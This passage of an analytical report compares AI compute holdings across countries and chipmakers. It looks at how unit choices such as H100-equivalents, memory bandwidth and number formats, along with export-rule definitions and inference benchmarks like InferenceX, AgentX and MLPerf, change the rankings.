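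Epoch AI's cluster count gave China a similar share, about 15%, for a different reason. It included only large clusters that researchers could identify, and measured them in 16-bit operations. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used the same data, treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound because they include only verified systems. But the count also misses American chips in smaller installations, so China's share of all AI compute could be higher or lower than 15%.

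### Other countries' announcements

Other governments announce compute in units that are even harder to compare. By late 2025, India's government had made about 38,000 GPUs available through its IndiaAI Mission. In July 2025, the British government set a target of 420 "AI exaflops" for its public research computers by 2030. The European Commission proposed up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The developers of Stargate UAE announced it as a 1-gigawatt project.

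Britain's AI exaflops and China's EFLOPS are different units. Britain's largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips with the same rating as the H100 and a published speed of 21 AI exaflops. That is about 3.9 PFLOPS per chip, four times the H100's 16-bit rating. Using 8-bit numbers doubles the rating, and sparsity, a feature that skips some of the zeros in a calculation, doubles it again.

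| Announcement | Published figure | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 1 gigawatt | 1.1 million with B300s, 2 million in Epoch AI's projection for 2028 |
| EU gigafactories | up to 500,000 chips | 0.5 million with H100s, 1.3 million with B200s |
| British target for 2030 | 420 AI exaflops | 106,000 |
| IndiaAI Mission, late 2025 | about 38,000 GPUs | about 38,000 if all were H100s |

Britain's target is 4% of China's official total for September 2026 when both are measured in H100e, but it would appear to be 16% if Britain's figure were read as Chinese EFLOPS. The same mistake would make Britain's plan look nearly as large as five European gigafactories filled with H100s, when it is about a fifth of that size.

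Whether the European Union or the United Arab Emirates ranks higher depends on which chips they install. The EU's gigafactories, if filled with B200s, would slightly exceed Stargate UAE with a gigawatt of B300s, but Stargate UAE would be well ahead if it reached Epoch AI's projection. Britain ranks above India if plans count, because its target is nearly three times India's 38,000 GPUs. Otherwise India ranks higher, since its pool is about seven times the size of Britain's Isambard-AI.

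The British and Indian figures cover public programmes, and the European and Emirati ones cover particular projects. They all leave out most of the chips that private companies run in the same countries, so none of them is a national total comparable with China's.

### Legal limits stated in a unit

US export rules set limits in particular units, and chip designers have adapted their products to those limits. The October 2022 rules restricted chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic performance and the speed of links between chips. Nvidia responded by slowing the links in the A800 and H800. After the US government tightened the arithmetic limits in October 2023, Nvidia designed the much weaker H20.

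The choice of unit affects China's totals. According to ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s and 1.5 million H20s. The H20s outnumbered the H800s by almost 13 to 1 but provided only 1.9 times as much rated compute in total.

In January 2025 the US government also set a limit on total compute for most countries. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) explains that each country in the middle tier, which included Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, could import chips with a combined "total processing performance" of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. This unit multiplies a chip's rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number. For an H100, that gives

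1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The limit was therefore about 50,000 H100s or, in 8-bit terms, about 20,000 B200s. A limit of 50,000 chips would have let a country buy 2.5 times as much compute by choosing B200s. Less powerful chips such as the H20 didn't count, so a country could have imported any number of them. The US government dropped the rule in May 2025, before the limits took effect.

The January 2026 rule that opened H200 sales to China limits them to half the volume sold to American customers. If the limit applies to each model separately, counting chips or processing performance gives the same result, because all H200s have the same rating. The unit would matter if the limit pooled different models. For every million B300s sold in the United States, the limit would then allow 500,000 H200s if it counted chips, but almost 1.3 million if it counted 8-bit performance.

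US records of export licences for China count chips. The US government approved sales of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). If they were all H200s, they would add 879,000 H100e, which is more than half of China's official total for the end of 2025. If they were all H20s, they would add only 132,000 H100e.

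The records mark these chips as "Approved, not shipped". China has also limited imports, and its customs officials initially blocked the H200, according to TIME. According to IFP, Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for China by early March 2026, before it temporarily stopped production to wait for Chinese approval. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong by November and that several large Chinese internet companies had received roughly 10,000 each. The chips in Hong Kong equal 23% of China's official total for September. They would already appear in a count of Nvidia's sales, but not in a count of the compute running in mainland China.

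## Rankings from tests and memory speed

Rated operations per second measure only arithmetic, which isn't always what slows an AI model down.

### Reading prompts and generating text

When a language model answers a request, it first reads the prompt and then generates the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A chip can process all of the prompt's tokens together, so its arithmetic speed usually limits how fast this first stage runs. But the chip has to read the model from memory again for each new token of the reply. Srivastava, Modi and colleagues, writing for the cloud company DigitalOcean, describe this second stage as strictly limited by memory bandwidth.

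The H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e, but it reads 4 terabytes per second from memory, compared with 3.35 for the H100. A model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters takes up 70 gigabytes, and processing a prompt of 10,000 tokens takes it about 1.4 quadrillion operations. At their rated speeds, an H100 does this in 0.7 seconds and an H20 in 4.7 seconds. For a single user, the H100 then generates 48 tokens per second and the H20 generates 57, so the H20 finishes first if the reply is longer than about 1,200 tokens.

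A working chip usually serves many users at once. It can read the model once and use it to generate a token for each of them, so the arithmetic per byte rises with the number of users:

operations per byte read ≈ 2 × number of users

An H100 can do about 590 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, and an H20 can do 74. In this example, the H20 therefore reaches its arithmetic limit at 37 users, while memory bandwidth limits the H100 until it has almost 300 users. With more than about 44 users per chip, the H100 generates more text in total. Memory bandwidth matters more in long conversations, because the chip also has to read separate stored data for each user.

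Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic rating as the H100 but 43% more memory bandwidth. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* reports that the H200 generates up to 1.9 times as much text as the H100 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Part of the gain probably comes from the H200's larger memory, which can hold more users' data at once. A fleet of 10,000 H200s could therefore generate more text with this model than 15,000 H100s, although it has a third less compute when measured in H100e.

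### Shipments weighted by memory bandwidth

The table below weights the January to September 2025 shipments by the makers' published memory speeds. These are 8 terabytes per second for the B200 and B300, 1.64 for the TPU v6e, 2.9 for Trainium2, 5.3 to 8 for AMD's chips, 1.6 for the Ascend 910B and 3.2 for the 910C. The table uses the corrected count for Amazon and treats all of Nvidia's H100s and H200s as H100s.

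| January to September 2025 | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Share of bandwidth | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 20.9 million | 69% | 65% |
| Google | 3.75 million | 12% | 20% |
| Amazon | 2.25 million | 7% | 6% |
| AMD | 1.86 million | 6% | 5% |
| Huawei | 1.68 million | 6% | 4% |
| Chips sold openly to China | 3.81 million | 12.5% | 5.2% |

The five makers rank in the same order by memory bandwidth as by H100e. Epoch AI's January count of Trainium2 chips would have given Amazon 4.1 million terabytes per second, more than Google, but the corrected count puts Amazon behind. Amazon would have needed about 1.3 million Trainium2s in these nine months to match Google, and it had about 775,000.

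Google's share is much smaller when measured by memory bandwidth because most of its new chips were TPU v6es. The v6e has 93% of the H100's arithmetic rating but only about half its bandwidth.

China's share more than doubles when compute is measured by memory bandwidth instead of H100e, mainly because the H20 provided 7% of the bandwidth but less than 1% of the H100e. The change of unit also makes Nvidia, rather than Huawei, China's largest supplier. Over the nine months, Huawei's Ascends had five times as much rated compute as Nvidia's H20s, but the H20s had 27% more memory bandwidth. Nvidia's lead is uncertain because the ranges for the two companies' shipments overlap.

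The mix of H100s and H200s has little effect on these shares. If every H100 in the data were an H200, Nvidia's share would rise by one percentage point and China's would fall from 12.5% to 12.1%.

The mix of chips matters more when comparing individual buyers. By memory bandwidth, ByteDance and Tencent return to joint second place among 2024 buyers of Hopper chips, with about 920,000 terabytes per second each if they bought only H20s. Meta had 750,000 if it bought only H100s, but would have been ahead of both if more than about half of its Hoppers were H200s.

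Google's lead as the largest owner of AI compute is also much smaller when measured by memory bandwidth. At the end of 2025, its TPUs had roughly 9.7 million terabytes per second, assuming that the fourth-quarter mix matched the early shipments. Its Nvidia chips added 4.1 to 4.8 million, depending on how many were H200s. Microsoft's fleet had 11.8 to 13.8 million. Google had 1.4 times as much compute as Microsoft in H100e, but only about 1.06 to 1.17 times as much bandwidth. Both companies' holdings are uncertain enough that Microsoft could have had more bandwidth than Google.

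### Number formats

A chip's weight can also change with the number format. The first two columns below divide each chip's rating by the H100's rating in the same format. The last column divides the chip's rating in its fastest format by the H100's 8-bit rating, because the H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | Fastest format |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| TPU v4 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
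| TPU v6e | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Trainium3 | 0.68 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| AMD MI355X | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| B300 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| Ascend 950 | not listed | 0.51 | 1.01 |

For most chips sold before 2025, the choice between 16-bit and 8-bit ratings makes no difference. Google's TPU v4 is an exception because, unlike the H100, it runs no faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. Even so, doubling the weight of every v4 would add less than 1% to Google's total.

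The choice of number format matters much more for the newest chips. A B300 equals five Ascend 950s in 8-bit arithmetic and almost seven in 4-bit. The ratio varies even more for Amazon's Trainium3, which is nearly four times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit but no faster in 4-bit than in 8-bit. A million Trainium3s would equal about 270,000 B300s in 16-bit arithmetic, 500,000 in 8-bit and 190,000 in 4-bit.

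Rating every chip in its fastest format would raise Nvidia's share of the January to September 2025 shipments from 65% to 78%. Google's share would fall from 20% to 12%, and China's from 5.2% to 3.1%. AMD would move ahead of Amazon, but the two are too close in either format to be certain of their order.

The number format can also affect policy forecasts. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from the American think tank IFP, projects that unrestricted H200 exports would shrink the US advantage over China to between 6.7-fold and 1.2-fold, depending on Chinese demand and on how widely developers adopt 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 does not support.

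A 4-bit rating probably overstates newer chips' advantage in generating text. An older chip can store a model's parameters as 4-bit numbers and convert them to a larger format after reading them. This halves the bytes it has to read compared with 8-bit numbers, though its arithmetic is no faster.

### Tests of Huawei's chips

The best-known test of the Ascend 910C comes from the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* reports that the chip reached 60% of the H100's inference performance, and that hand-tuned software could raise this. Qi, in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, traces the figure to an article on WeChat and gives it as "up to 60 percent". According to xpu.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910*, the DeepSeek reports behind the figure are no longer online. Outsiders therefore can't check which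 model, number format or number of users the figure applies to.

The 60% result is lower than either specification suggests. The 910C has 77% of the H100's compute by Epoch AI's weights and 96% of its memory bandwidth. Immature software could explain the difference. A weight of 0.60 would lower Huawei's total for January to September 2025 from 396,000 H100e to about 320,000, which would put it further behind AMD.

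Blablová and Rahman apply the 60% to the H100's rated speed, which gives the 910C 593 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 80% of its rated maximum. But they also cite SemiAnalysis tests in which the H100 reached only 700 to 750 trillion, about 70% to 75% of its rating. Taking 60% of that measured speed gives 420 to 450 trillion for the 910C, or less than 60% of its maximum. Both conversions are rough, because a test of running models may depend on memory as much as arithmetic.

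Huawei's chips have had more trouble with training. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. The chips' rated performance therefore greatly overstated the compute DeepSeek could use for that job.

Huawei has reported a much better result for a large group of its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working* describes a paper in which Huawei and the Chinese start-up SiliconFlow tested DeepSeek's R1 model on CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 linked 910Cs. According to the paper, the system outperformed Nvidia's H800 and H100. Huawei had an interest in the outcome, and both Nvidia chips are older than the Blackwells that CloudMatrix competes with.

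This doesn't necessarily contradict DeepSeek's 60% figure. R1 contains many specialised parts, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Spreading the experts over hundreds of linked chips leaves fewer for each chip to hold and run, which helps make up for weaker chips.

### CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's NVL72

Nvidia's closest equivalent to CloudMatrix is the NVL72, which links 72 Blackwell chips in one rack. The comparison below uses ratings because there are no comparable public measurements of the two systems. The power figures use the B200's IT power per chip for Nvidia and, for Huawei, the 480 H100e per megawatt that Epoch AI's estimates imply for the Horinger campus.

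| | CloudMatrix 384 | NVL72 with B200s | CloudMatrix ÷ NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| H100e | 295 | 182 | 1.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Combined link speed (terabytes per second) | 154 | 65 | 2.4 |
| IT power (kilowatts) | about 610 | about 150 | 4.1 |
| H100e per chip | 0.77 | 2.53 | 0.30 |
| H100e per megawatt | about 480 | 1,215 | 0.40 |

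CloudMatrix ranks first as a whole system, with 1.6 times the compute and twice the memory bandwidth of the NVL72. But it uses more than five times as many chips and about four times as much power. It also fills 16 racks rather than one, so the NVL72 has about ten times as much compute per rack.

Even CloudMatrix's lead as a whole system depends on the number format. If the 910C ran no faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit numbers, CloudMatrix would have about 148 H100e, fewer than the NVL72. If the 910C does run faster with 8-bit numbers, CloudMatrix reaches about 578 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, but an NVL72 with B300s is rated at 972 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second.

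Adding more chips makes the comparison harder. Huawei plans to link 8,192 Ascend 950s in a single system, but Epoch AI notes that messages between distant chips would share slower parts of the network. In CloudMatrix 384 and the NVL72, all the chips can communicate at full speed at the same time. Multiplying one chip's rating by 8,192 could therefore overstate how much work the planned system can do.

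### Tests of TPUs, Trainium and AMD chips

Public benchmarks now cover several of Nvidia's competitors. SemiAnalysis runs one called InferenceX. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that Google's TPU v7 delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar on this benchmark than Nvidia's B200 and B300. The test used 8-bit numbers and Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters.

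That advantage is much smaller than the chips' prices suggest. At Epoch AI's prices, a dollar buys 2.9 times as much rated compute in TPU v7s as in B200s. Adding $33 per watt for servers and buildings, as in the earlier cost comparison, reduces the ratio to 1.6, close to the best result in the test. The match is encouraging, but the two estimates may not include the same costs.

SemiAnalysis's newer benchmark, AgentX, tests how systems run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) introduced it in August in *AgentX* as an open-source test that supports contexts of up to a million tokens. According to Faisal (2026), in *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark*, it replays real coding sessions, initially 393 shared by Claude Code users. The median request has about 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens.

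Agents need less arithmetic than those numbers might suggest, because a system can reuse its stored results for text it has already read. AgentX requests reuse over 95% of their input. If that applied to the median request, at most about 7,000 tokens would be new. The chip would still process up to 16 new tokens for each one it generated, while also reading the stored data for a very long conversation. Neither arithmetic nor memory bandwidth alone would therefore predict its performance well.

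Amazon submitted its first Trainium3 results to the AgentX benchmark in November 2026. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports that Trainium3 beat the GB300 NVL72, a rack of B300s combined with Nvidia's own processors, by 4% and delivered up to 2.28 times as much performance per dollar. Nvidia's system began its replies sooner. Both systems ran a GLM model with 744 billion parameters in 4-bit format. A Trainium3 is rated at less than a fifth of a B300's 4-bit compute, so the result suggests that the rating is a poor guide to performance on this kind of work.

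The 2.28 figure is a maximum from preview results, and the comparison didn't include Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems. Chen, Shan and Gao (2026), in *AWS Challenger*, are more cautious, saying that Trainium3 and TPUs are competitive with the GB300 on the cost of generating tokens and sometimes beat it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed*, notes that OpenAI ran the tests of its own Jalapeno chip and compared it with a product that Nvidia had already replaced.

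A larger system can rank first in a speed test without having faster chips. In September 2026 the industry group MLCommons published results for MLPerf Inference, a set of standard tests. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that a cluster of 512 AMD MI355Xs came first in the DeepSeek R1 test, while Nvidia's GB300 and GB200 entries had 288 chips each. AMD's cluster had about 1.78 times as many chips, so it would have to be more than 1.78 times as fast for its chips to be faster individually. The order also varied by AI model. AMD beat the GB200 on Llama 2 70B, but the GB300 led on GPT-OSS 120B.

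Vera Rubin was 95% faster than the GB300 in the same round, with 72 chips in the system. A Rubin chip has 2.75 times the memory bandwidth of a B300, so the measured gain was smaller than the specification suggests. Software for the new system may still improve, as software changes have made Nvidia's existing chips up to 60% faster since the previous round.

### Measuring delivered work

A ranking by delivered work would count how many requests a fleet can complete in a given time. For each type of chip and system, the calculation is

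delivered work = chips running × requests completed on time per chip per second

Counting only requests completed on time matters because a system can complete more requests if users wait longer. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives an example from a newer MLCommons test. With 1,536 requests at once, a Vera Rubin system generated 48,929 tokens per second, but each user received 32 per second, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. With five requests at once, the total fell to 804 tokens per second, but each user received 161. The ranking of two systems could reverse between the heavier and lighter loads.

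The software also has to be the same, or at least equally good. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which a GB300 produced 1,920 tokens per second with one software package and 9,228 with another, at the same speed for each user. That nearly fivefold difference is larger than the gap between many of the chips in this comparison.

Epoch AI's index, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic, and expresses results in GB300-equivalents. Nexithon Technologies reports that, on this index, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for running agents, though the GB300's 8-bit rating is only 2.5 times as high. By that measure, 4,000 GB300s match 100,000 H100s, but they count as only about 10,000 H100e.

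Memory size helps explain why the gap is so large. In 4-bit format, the GLM model in Amazon's test takes up at least 372 GB. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB, which leaves about 33 GB per chip for users' conversations. A GB300 NVL72 has about 20,700 GB, which leaves 283 GB per chip. The links between chips also matter. In the index, a GB300 in an NVL72 has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a group of eight, although the two have the same processor.

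Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies the index to Epoch AI's chip sales data. Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A company that stopped buying new chips would therefore fall behind almost twice as fast in agent capacity as in 8-bit compute.

The index estimates performance from a model of the hardware and workload rather than measuring it directly. Using it to rank companies would require knowing how each company links its chips, which shipment and ownership estimates don't show. A company's B300s could count for almost twice as much in one kind of system as in another.

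Ranking fleets by direct measurement is harder, because the main public results come from recent chips and well-tuned systems. It would also require results for Google's TPU v5es, Meta's MTIA chips, China's H20s and Ascends, and the other chips that companies already own. Training would need a separate test, since a chip that runs models well may train them badly.

A comparison per watt would also need measured power, because chips often draw much less than their TDP when generating text. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, has begun to measure how many agents a system can serve per megawatt while keeping response times within set limits, using a benchmark called AA-AgentPerf. The results are for individual systems, so estimating the output of a company's whole fleet would still require knowing how many of each system it runs and how busy they are.
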